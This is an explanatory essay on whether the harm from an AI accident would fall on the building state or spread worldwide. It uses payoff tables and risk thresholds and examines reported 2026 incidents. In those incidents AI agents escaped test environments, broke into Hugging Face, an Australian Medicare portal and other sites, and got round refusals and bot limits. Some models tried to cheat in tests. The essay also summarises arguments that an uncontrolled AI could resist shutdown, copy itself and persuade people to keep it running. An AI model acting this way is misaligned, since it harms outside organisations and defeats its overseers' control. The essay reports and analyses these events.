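# Whether AI accident risk falls on the developing state or on the whole world

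## What it means for AI accident risk to be local or global

AI accident risk is the risk that an artificial intelligence system does serious harm that nobody who built it intended. Researchers and governments disagree about how large this risk is and where the harm would fall. Suppose a state trains a highly capable system and puts it in charge of the national electricity grid. The system starts to pursue a goal that its engineers did not give it, overrides their commands, and keeps running when they try to shut it down. The harm is local if the system can reach only domestic equipment. The state's hospitals and factories lose power for weeks and its taxpayers pay for the damage, but other countries are unaffected. The harm is global if copies of the system spread to computers in dozens of countries, causing blackouts in places whose governments never trained an AI system and had no say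 over this one.

The location of the damage from an AI accident matters to a state whose neighbours want it to give up building an AI system. The state has its own reasons to be careful if the damage would stay at home, but if most of it would fall abroad, its neighbours are asking it to forgo a benefit largely for their sake, and it may want something in return. A state that lacks the chips, engineers or money to build such a system worries instead about whether someone else's decision can ruin it. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the United Kingdom's AI safety summit in November 2023, describes many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, quotes that line, but it describes many risks together and does not establish how much of the damage from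 any particular accident would cross a border.

### Accidents, loss of control and restraint

An AI accident is serious harm from a system that acts against its developers' intentions. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) distinguish accidents from misuse, where someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm, and from structural risks such as unemployment or military conflict, which arise because the technology changes the conditions under which people and governments act. The formal model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) combines uncontrolled systems, misuse and instability between great powers into a single cost, which therefore covers more than accidents.

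Loss of control is an accident in which people can no longer correct or stop the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it somewhat more narrowly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. It reports that some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Loss-of-control scenarios also differ in how far and how fast the harm spreads.

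*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) divides loss of control into three degrees, of which only the most severe is global by definition. It reviewed existing definitions, found no agreement among them, and placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. "Deviation" covers events too small or too brief to reach the economic threshold that United States agencies use to identify national-level emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, which in practice means human extinction. A bounded event could devastate one country or affect forty, and the severity axis would rate the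 two cases the same if the same number of people suffered to the same extent.

A builder state is one whose government or companies develop frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable ones. An exposed state is one that another state's AI accident could harm. A state can be both, since builders can be exposed to each other's accidents.

Restraint can mean not building at all, delaying, or building more slowly and more safely. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and research organisation, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for a milder approach he called "pacing the frontier", which means slowing development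 so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

### Whose loss it is

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone other than the party whose decision caused it. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars over a brake fault. A failure could injure the people in the car, as well as pedestrians and other drivers, who had not bought the product. The harm to pedestrians and other drivers is the externality, and a company will probably spend too little on preventing it because the company does not bear a matching cost. The company already has a reason to prevent harm to itself or its customers, though it may still give that reason too little weight.

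Which harms count as external depends on whether the developer is a company or a state. If a company's system blacks out the city around its offices, most of the damage is external to the company. For the state, only the damage abroad is external, at least if the government counts its citizens' losses as its own. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms whose profits end permanently when a common disaster strikes, and lost profits are the only harm the firms take into account. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but a state can lose much more than profits.

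The harm from an AI accident can fall on the builder alone. *To regulate or not* (2019) models teams racing for AI supremacy. In its main case, called personal risk, only the team that omitted safety precautions suffers if disaster follows.

Accident risk can also fall on everyone, including the builder, and much of the formal work on AI races assumes this. An early race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) gives every competitor a payoff of zero after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that this implies the disaster affects all of them equally. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats uncontrolled superintelligence as a "public cost" that threatens both developer and rival.

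The harm can also fall mainly on other countries and only lightly on the builder. This could happen if the builder sells its system chiefly in foreign markets, or if it has the engineers and spare capacity to recover quickly from a failure that cripples poorer neighbours. Abraham and colleagues assume a harm common to both countries, but they acknowledge as a limitation of their model that one country may be better able than a peer to push the risks of an uncontrolled system onto others.

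Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, distinguishes private costs, costs that third parties bear in full, and costs that every player bears. Tan argues that artificial general intelligence, AI able to do all human cognitive work, belongs in the last group. Tan contrasts it with conventional industrial accidents such as Chernobyl, because a misaligned system could cause unbounded, global damage. Chernobyl is a slightly awkward example, since its fallout drifted over much of Europe, which shows that an accident can be bounded without being local.

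### Two comparisons behind one question

A few letters make the distinctions easier to hold on to. A catastrophe, in these definitions, is an AI accident on the largest scale.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| r | What the builder state gains by building |
| w | What all other states together gain when it builds |
| p | The chance that its system causes a catastrophe |
| h | Own loss: what the builder state loses in that catastrophe |
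| E | Outside loss: what all other states together lose in the same catastrophe |

A self-interested builder weighs r against the chance p of losing h and ignores w and E, which are other people's gains and losses. None of these quantities is known with any precision. Roussel and colleagues add that governments act on how much harm they believe losing control would cause, regardless of how much it would actually cause.

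The claim that the risk is global and not local can rest on either of two comparisons. One keeps the total damage fixed but moves part of it abroad. If an accident does 100 units of damage and all of it falls on the builder, the builder's loss, h, is 100 and the loss to the rest of the world, E, is 0. If the builder instead loses 25 and the rest of the world loses 75, the total is the same, but the builder's own loss is three quarters smaller.

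The other comparison holds the builder's loss fixed and adds losses abroad. The builder's loss, h, is 100 in both versions, while the loss abroad, E, is 0 if the accident stays at home and, say, 900 if it spreads. The world's total loss is therefore ten times larger in the second version. Human extinction fits this comparison, since deaths abroad do not reduce the number of deaths in the builder state. A leak of toxic material that poisons either the builder's soil or its neighbour's is closer to the comparison with a fixed total.

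Models with two competitors usually need one more quantity, the spillover share β. This is a rival's loss from the builder's accident divided by the builder's own loss, so 0 means purely local harm and 1 means equally shared harm. *To regulate or not* uses a closely related quantity, the fraction of its payoff that a careful team loses when a careless competitor causes a disaster. The careless team loses its own payoff whatever the fraction is, so a higher fraction increases the total loss without shifting any of it from one team to the other.

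The spillover share, β, does not specify whether a comparison holds the builder's loss, h, or the total loss fixed. If h stays at 100 while β rises from 0 to 1, the rival's loss rises from 0 to 100 and the total doubles. If the total stays at 100, the same change in β cuts the builder's loss to 50, because h is then 100 / (1 + β). With more than one other state, a low β can also accompany a large combined loss to those states, E. If ten states each lose a fifth of what the builder loses, β is only 0.2, but E is twice h.

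### Payoff tables and three games

A builder with a rival also has to consider what the rival will do. Game theorists describe this with a payoff table, which lists each side's payoff for every combination of choices. In the table below, two states can each restrain themselves or race. The numbers are invented, higher is better, and state A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
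|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs and also races, so both end up with 1 although both could have had 3.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a race. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects, interrogated separately, who each gain by betraying the other.

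The problem changes if racing against a restrained rival brings 2 instead of 5, perhaps because the prize is smaller or the danger greater. Restraint is now A's best reply to restraint, though racing is still its best reply to racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone, but both sides prefer mutual restraint. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

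Now suppose also that restraint yields 2 instead of 0 when the rival races. Restraint is then the dominant strategy, meaning that each side does better by holding back whether or not the other races, and the game becomes a harmony game.

| One state's payoff when | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony game |
|---|---|---|---|
| both restrain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| it restrains and the rival races | 0 | 0 | 2 |
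| it races and the rival restrains | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |

How much a state must trust its rival before restraining itself depends on the game. Askell and colleagues say a player should cooperate if, given how likely it thinks the other is to cooperate, it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting. With the numbers above, a state in the stag hunt should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust is enough, because a state gains by racing even if it is sure its rival will hold back. In the harmony game a state should restrain itself whatever it expects its rival to do.

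Authors use different names for much the same situations. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the stag hunt a "trust dilemma", while Abraham and colleagues call it a "coordination game". Roussel and colleagues sort the possibilities into worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states find it rational to pause. Trust has the structure of a stag hunt. In Preemption, which includes but is not limited to the prisoner's dilemma, a race is the only stable outcome. They add a lopsided world, Subversion, in which the leading state pauses and the lagging one races to overtake it.

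*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* denies that a race to superintelligence is one, arguing that the dangers are great enough to make a state hold back if it believes its rival will. The dispute is about payoffs rather than definitions. The payoffs depend on how much a state gains by winning, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much of the harm falls on that state.

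### Payments for restraint and payments for exposure

Two-player tables leave out every state that cannot build AI. Roussel and colleagues defend the choice of two players on the grounds that few places have the computing infrastructure and talent. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict who will race, but it omits the losses of exposed states with no AI industry. Those states can still play a part through payments, which they could either make or receive.

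A restraint payment goes to a state in return for its restraint, and may be cash, technology or access to someone else's systems. An exposure payment goes from a builder state to the states it puts at risk. In the electricity case, the neighbours make a restraint payment if they pay the builder to keep its system switched off. The builder makes an exposure payment if it switches the system on and pays the neighbours for the danger. Much of the argument over compensation is about which payment is appropriate, since a restraint payment implies that the state was free to build, while an exposure payment implies that it owes compensation for the danger. A state that could never build has no restraint to sell, but it may still be asked to help pay for another state's restraint, and it may have a claim against a builder that goes ahead.

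## How far the harm from an AI accident could spread

How far the harm from an AI accident spreads depends on what connects the failing system to people elsewhere. The harm may begin in the builder's institutions and infrastructure, pass through networks and software that many countries share, occur wherever foreign customers use the system, or come from a system that nobody can control and that can act anywhere. A series of small accidents in 2026 provides fairly good evidence about shared networks, some evidence about builders' infrastructure, and very little about anything worse.

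### The accidents of 2026

The most serious accident began in a test at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could break into software, using weaker safeguards than its public products have. The models worked as agents, choosing their own actions on a computer to carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on very hard problems escaped their closed test environment and looked for answers on other companies' systems. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack did not improve their scores, because most of the agents already had an answer and had wrongly predicted that the grading software would reject it.

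METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

A few weeks earlier, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine had entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal refused it certain information. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI says that the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review found no evidence of access to patients' records. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026), a reporter for Fortune, says the company confirmed this only after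 Reuters had published the story. The agents also behaved in unexpected ways on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Department of Education, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

Models from other American developers have broken into outside systems too. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026) describes a similar breach by a Meta model.

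The evidence about Google is weaker. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the small Ukrainian news site bzh.life, reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies in May. It calls this the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April date.

| When (2026) | Builder's country | Victims and their country | Actual harm | Account |
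|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April | United States (Anthropic) | Three organisations, country unconfirmed | Unauthorised access to their systems | CTech |
| May | United States (Google) | Three companies, country unconfirmed | Unauthorised access to their systems | bzh.life |
| Before July | United States (OpenAI) | A wiki site, Germany | Agents took over the site | Nolan |
| 18 June | United States (OpenAI) | Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Access to non-public files, but no evidence of access to patient records | Information Age |
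| July | United States (OpenAI) | Hugging Face, United States | Loss of limited private data and of credentials for several internal systems | OpenAI |
| Summer | United States (OpenAI) | Securities and Exchange Commission and Department of Education, United States | Agents reposted public information and found developer keys, but apparently exposed nothing confidential | Los Angeles Times |
| Disclosed in August | United States (Meta) | One organisation, country unconfirmed | Unauthorised access to its systems | Nairametrics |

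The list is incomplete. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and is still searching roughly 50 petabytes of data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). Every builder in the table is American, which may be mainly because American builders disclose more of their accidents. Until the victims' countries are confirmed, the breaches by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models are not evidence for or against spread across borders.

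The damage has been small by the standards of ordinary crime. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) compares it with a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, which exposed the personal and health information of around 12.9 million people and eventually forced the company into administration. Some of the agents' other activity was less serious than it sounds. Fortune (2026) reported in September that they had reached an FBI database, but it was meant to publish public crime figures, and researchers said the agents had only got around restrictions on automated visitors.

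No victim is known to have received compensation, though Australia has received an apology. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing. It was meant for developers and researchers to build security tools, not to cover Hugging Face's own losses, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed to provide it by late July (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). In September a public-interest law group that was not itself a victim sued OpenAI over the attack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says it is without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

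These accidents crossed borders easily but also did damage in the country where they began. Hugging Face lost data, two federal agencies had to investigate, and OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts the cost of OpenAI's review at more than $500,000 a day. So the builder's own loss (h) and the outside loss (E) were both above zero.

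The ratio between them can't be used to predict how a catastrophe would spread its losses. Most of the known cost came from investigation and repair, and the victims were mostly organisations that happened to hold something an agent was looking for. A disaster that killed people or stopped power grids would do its damage by other means and could divide the losses quite differently.

### Failure inside the builder's own institutions

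Some of the July damage was confined to OpenAI. On 4 July heavy activity by the agents knocked out an internal service that supplied software to the company's systems, and by 19 July agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected customers' data or how its products worked. An accident that stops at this stage harms the developer but not other countries.

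An AI accident is comparatively easy to contain when one organisation owns the machines and one government can order it to switch them off, but somebody has to notice the accident first. OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One team at the company saw agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. The alert that led investigators to the full story came about seven weeks later, on 19 July, and by then the agents had already breached Hugging Face.

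An AI accident can also harm other countries even if the system never leaves the country where the accident happens. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that a large share of the world's advanced chips are made in Taiwan. The paper's argument is about a war over the island, but an AI accident that shut down its factories for months would also leave foreign buyers short of chips. In general, the more other countries rely on what the state building the AI produces, the further the harm from a domestic accident spreads. Stockpiles and alternative suppliers reduce the effect.

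Military systems are a more dangerous example. Rendall and colleagues worry that a race would speed up the automation of warfare until states let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that they will not do this, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would refrain. They cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. A fault in an automated launch system would lie entirely within the builder's armed forces, but its first victims would be abroad, and retaliation would then cause losses in the builder's own country. Keeping a human in charge of the decision is the obvious safeguard, although people in a crisis may rely too heavily on the AI's recommendations.

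### Spread through shared networks and software

A country far from an AI's developer can evidently be exposed to an accident involving an AI agent just by having useful information online. The agent went to Australian websites because its task concerned medical spending and Australian agencies had relevant figures. Early on, the deputy prime minister described the contacts with three sites other than Medicare's as "entirely normal". OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government sites in Australia.

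Shared software can spread harm beyond the systems an agent reaches itself. In July, OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws in a product that OpenAI had obtained from an outside supplier, JFrog. Any other customer running the same version presumably had the same flaws until JFrog fixed them. The agents also collected credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions. Anthropic's accident also involved shared software. The malicious package was on PyPI, a public library from which programmers all over the world install components. It ran on only 15 systems, but nothing about PyPI limited it to American computers.

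The main limit on harm by this route is ordinary computer security, such as keeping systems separate, fixing flaws and cancelling stolen passwords. The Medicare portal was separate from the main Medicare system and held aggregate statistics rather than individual histories, so an agent that got past the portal's defences found little that could hurt anyone. If a system holding patients' records had had the same weakness, an equally careless search for an answer could have exposed them.

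Containment also depends on how quickly a warning reaches the victim. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. Australia waited much longer, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which reconstructs the sequence from emails and messages that the government released in November. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, eight weeks after it happened, but did not tell Australia until 10 September. It then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Security staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

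OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old records, so part of that delay had nothing to do with the border. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that it should have spoken sooner. The twelve-week delay did little harm because the incident was slow and minor, but a fast-spreading accident would leave no time for a message to sit in an unattended inbox.

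### Failure of systems that foreign customers use

An AI system sold abroad can cause harm in every country that uses it. Suppose hospitals in thirty countries use one company's model to set drug doses, and a faulty update makes it recommend doses that are too high. Patients would be harmed in all thirty, perhaps on the same day, and the harm in the country that built the model would be proportional to its own hospitals' use of it. Hospitals that kept a second supplier, or staff who could calculate doses by hand, would be less affected than those that relied on the model completely.

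If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can correct or withdraw it everywhere at once. Withdrawal stops the error but also leaves foreign customers without the service, so some of the burden of containing the accident falls abroad. A developer has no such control over a model that it has published for anyone to download. That lack of control helped Hugging Face in July, when commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigation from an intrusion. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. If that model had contained a dangerous fault, Z.ai could have issued a warning but could not have switched off Hugging Face's copy.

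None of the accidents in the table is a good test of this route. An internal research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public product. Products on sale have more safeguards, but also far more users. The nearest thing to evidence may come from British government researchers, who examine models built elsewhere. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) describes their disclosures, among others, and models tried to cheat in their tests too.

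The distinction between states that build AI and states that buy it could also become less clear. Australian security agencies want the country to let firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models there, so that it gains "access and influence" over leading systems. Australia would then have more say in how the companies work, and it would also host the kind of research infrastructure that OpenAI's agents disrupted in July.

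### Loss of control over a system that can act anywhere

Rendall and colleagues argue that losing control of superintelligence could endanger human survival everywhere. They reason that power, resources and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a system with a goal its makers did not intend would have reason to resist being switched off. If it were far cleverer than people, it would probably succeed. It could spread copies of itself through the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or gain bargaining power by breaking into critical systems. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that such a system might send its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise them world domination.

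According to this argument, the system might kill people without hating them, by using up resources they needed. On this view, neither the victims' nationality nor the builder's would matter, because borders mark the limits of a government's authority and no government would have authority over the system.

There is now some experimental support for one step in the argument, that an AI could persuade people to leave it on. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. However, persuading a stranger to give to charity is very different from persuading an engineer to leave a dangerous machine on.

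Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey as evidence that the worry is widely held. Forty per cent of the AI researchers surveyed thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This result does not show how far the harm would spread, because a power-seeking system might be weak enough to stop. Rendall and colleagues also say that none of these scenarios is inevitable.

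### Why the losses might stay bounded

The case for bounded losses starts from physical constraints. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues treat as a sceptic, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He and others also note that even brilliant ideas require procurement and production to carry out. Fearon's argument about deterrents concerns states using AI against each other, but both points also apply to an uncontrolled system. It would need factories, materials, electricity and time, and people could use that time to cut off its supplies.

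Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, and give the example of viruses, which were hard to imagine before modern medicine. The reply seems right, but it supports only the claim that a global catastrophe is possible, not that one is likely.

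Some also doubt that AI systems will improve themselves so fast that people can't stop them. Rendall and colleagues single out the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) as one of the strongest pieces against such rapid self-improvement. If improvement is gradual, people will still be able to overpower the first systems that slip out of control, and governments will have learned from several smaller accidents before a large one becomes possible.

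The July attack gives this side some support. Hundreds of agents cooperated, but clumsily. OpenAI quotes a message from one agent saying that others were blocking its work and had ignored requests to pause. The models were also still running in OpenAI's own evaluations, so the company could begin stopping them and then restrict access to the model responsible. The attack seems to count only as a deviation, the mildest degree on the scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

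The same events also weaken some experts' hope, reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. OpenAI's monitoring caught the agents only after they had entered another company's systems. OpenAI says that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable. Stopping one company's evaluations would not halt an attack by agents running on thousands of other people's computers.

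Much of the disagreement is therefore about a threshold, the point at which a system becomes more capable than everyone trying to stop it. If a system crosses that point, Rendall and colleagues' account of global harm is hard to dispute, and h is as large as it can be. Below the threshold, people keep some ability to contain the damage. Experts disagree about whether anyone would detect a misaligned system before it crossed the threshold. Even a bounded accident could affect dozens of countries, and it matters a great deal which ones.

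### Which states would be hit hardest

States that develop AI have some reason to fear that an accident would harm them most. They will probably use their own systems early and in important places, so a hidden fault is likely to appear there first. Their laboratories also run new models before those models are safe enough to sell, which is why OpenAI's own infrastructure was among the first things its agents damaged. A country whose hospitals and banks hardly use AI has less to lose when an AI product fails.

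However, using little AI does not protect a state from harm that comes through a network, where the quality of its security matters more. Australia, a rich country with a capable signals intelligence agency, failed to detect the Medicare breach. Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the inquiry that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The portal was an ageing system that the government has since decided to replace. Countries with older systems and fewer specialists would presumably do worse, although nobody has tested this, and a country with few services online also has fewer ways in.

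Defending against AI agents may require AI. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2 to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, which helped contain the breach. A ministry without the computers to run such a model, or the staff to use it, would have to ask a foreign company for help, possibly the one whose system caused the problem. Hospitals or power stations could have to wait for that help.

Kwon also told the inquiry that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites from agents. The advice is sensible, but organisations that did not build the agents would have to pay for this protection even if no accident ever happened. Rich states can afford this more easily than poor ones.

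The builder's government also learns first that a system is misbehaving, so it can disconnect its own power stations and hospitals while other governments are still unaware of the danger. A builder that relies heavily on AI could therefore lose more than its neighbours in a sudden failure, but less than they do in one that takes a week to spread.

There appears to be no published estimate of how the losses from a catastrophic AI accident would divide between the builder and everyone else, and formal models of AI races assume a division.

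As a first estimate, an American AI accident that killed everyone would cause about 23 times as much loss outside the United States as inside it, if every death counts equally, because the country has about 4 per cent of the world's people. Measured by economic output, of which the United States has roughly a quarter, the loss outside would be only about three times as large. For China, which has about a sixth of both people and output, the ratio is around five on either measure. The shares can't be calculated this way for an accident with limited harm, because they would depend on which systems failed and how soon each country found out.

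## When a state's own losses are enough to make it hold back

A state that is free to build a dangerous system and has no rival to worry about may still hold back to protect itself. If its government cares only about its own citizens, the decision depends on what they stand to gain and lose. An extinction caused by an American system would kill about 23 foreigners for every American, but an American government of this kind would ignore the foreigners' deaths when deciding whether to build it.

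### The point at which one state stops

In the simplest model, a state that does not build gets nothing and loses nothing. If it builds, there is a chance p that the system causes a catastrophe, which costs the state h. Otherwise the system works and the state gains r. On average, then, success brings the state (1 − p)r and catastrophe costs it ph, so it builds if

(1 − p)r > ph.

Adding pr to both sides gives r > p(r + h). The state therefore builds as long as p is below

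r / (r + h).

This threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the state's own loss, so it rises as the gain grows and falls as the loss grows.

The same calculation for the whole world includes the gain to other states, w, and their loss, E. The world does better on average if the state builds as long as (1 − p)(r + w) exceeds p(h + E), which means that p must be below

(r + w) / (r + w + h + E).

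Both formulas assume that a government goes by averages. One that dreads ruin more than it values an equally large gain would stop sooner.

Suppose that r is 100, h is 400 and other states gain nothing from the system. If an accident would harm only the builder, E is 0 and both thresholds are 100/500, or 20 per cent, so the builder holds back exactly when that is best for the world. If other states would also lose 3,600 in an accident, the builder's threshold is still 20 per cent, but the world's falls to 100/4,100, or about 2.4 per cent. The table shows the average results of building in the second case.

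| Chance of catastrophe | Builder | All other states | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +90 | −72 | +18 |
| 10% | +50 | −360 | −310 |
| 25% | −25 | −900 | −925 |

At a 10 per cent accident risk, the builder goes ahead because it expects to gain 50, though this leaves everyone else 360 worse off on average. Anywhere between 2.4 and 20 per cent, the builder expects to gain, but others can expect to lose more than it gains. At 25 per cent, the builder holds back out of self-interest, which also protects the other states without their having to ask.

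A self-interested state may also delay, or build more safely, well before it reaches its threshold. Lowering p is worth the reduction times (r + h) to the builder. In the example, a delay that cut the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent would be worth 25 to the builder and 205 to the world. The builder would accept this delay, or any other measure with the same effect, if it lost less than 25 by doing so. It would refuse if it lost between 25 and 205, even though the measure would be worth more than that loss to the world.

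### When the damage moves abroad

In that example, the outside losses were added to the builder's own, so its threshold did not change. The result is quite different if the total damage is fixed and part of it shifts from the builder to other states. Suppose a catastrophe always causes 4,000 in total damage and r is still 100.

| Builder's share of the damage | Own loss (h) | Outside loss (E) | Builder's threshold | World's threshold |
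|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,000 | 0 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 400 | 3,600 | 20% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 40 | 3,960 | 71% | 2.4% |

A state that bears 1 per cent of the damage would switch on a system that was more likely than not to cause a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe were 50 per cent, the state's expected gain would be 30, while the expected loss for the world as a whole would be 1,950.

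The middle row has the same numbers as the earlier example. The builder in that row takes no more risk than one that would lose 400 in an accident that harmed nobody else, but it takes much more risk than it would if it bore the whole loss of 4,000. The claim that a state will be reckless because AI risk is global is therefore strongest for bounded accidents that happen mostly in export markets, such as those caused by a faulty medical model used in thirty countries but hardly at all in the one that built it.

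### When other states want the system built

Self-interest can also make a builder too cautious from the world's point of view. Suppose harm is purely local, with h at 400 and E at 0, but a successful system would bring other states a gain of 100, as large as the builder's own. An example might be a system that discovers medicines for patients everywhere but runs in laboratories and power stations at home. The builder's threshold is still 20 per cent, while the world's is now 200/600, or 33 per cent.

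If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, the builder expects to lose 25 and refuses. Other states would have expected to gain 75, so they may press the builder to go ahead or offer to share the cost. Their interest does not make the danger more acceptable to the people living beside the system. The world's total is positive only because it adds foreign patients' gains to the builder's losses.

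More generally, a builder will accept more risk than the world would want if E/h is greater than w/r, and less if E/h is smaller. The two thresholds are the same if the gains spread abroad in the same proportion as the losses. With an outside loss of 3,600, nine times the builder's own, other states would have to gain 900 from a working system for the world's threshold to rise to 20 per cent. Anyone who thinks that AI will enrich all countries about equally therefore has less reason to expect the builder's interest to differ from the world's, even if an accident could kill people everywhere. But a state may find it easier to keep the gains at home than the harm, since it can sell its system at a high price or refuse to export it.

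### Why extinction is a special case

If an AI accident kills everyone, the state that built the AI loses its whole population and everything they would have had. It would lose almost as much if the accident killed only its own people. An extinction risk therefore gives that state as strong a selfish reason for restraint as any accident could.

In a smaller accident, by contrast, some of the harm abroad can add to the builder's own losses. A state whose trading partners collapse loses its markets and suppliers, and a state that survives a disaster may need foreign help to recover.

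How much a government thinks it would lose from human extinction depends partly on how far ahead it looks. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, contrasts extinction with the disasters economists usually study, such as recessions and wars, in which consumption falls and later recovers. To represent extinction, Leigh multiplies the wellbeing of each future year by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards. A government that counts only its living citizens loses less than one that also counts the unborn, for which the wellbeing of every later year is lost, but its loss is still enormous.

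The risk of extinction may itself make a government less willing to invest for the long term. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a theoretical paper, reasons that people who might die young still have a reason to make such investments if they care about their children, who will live to benefit, but extinction would kill the children too. As that risk rises, people give less weight to the future, and long-term investments become less attractive to them, including those that would prevent extinction. This would weaken a government's case for research that would make AI safer in thirty years, but it matters less when the government is deciding whether to switch on a system that could kill its own voters next year.

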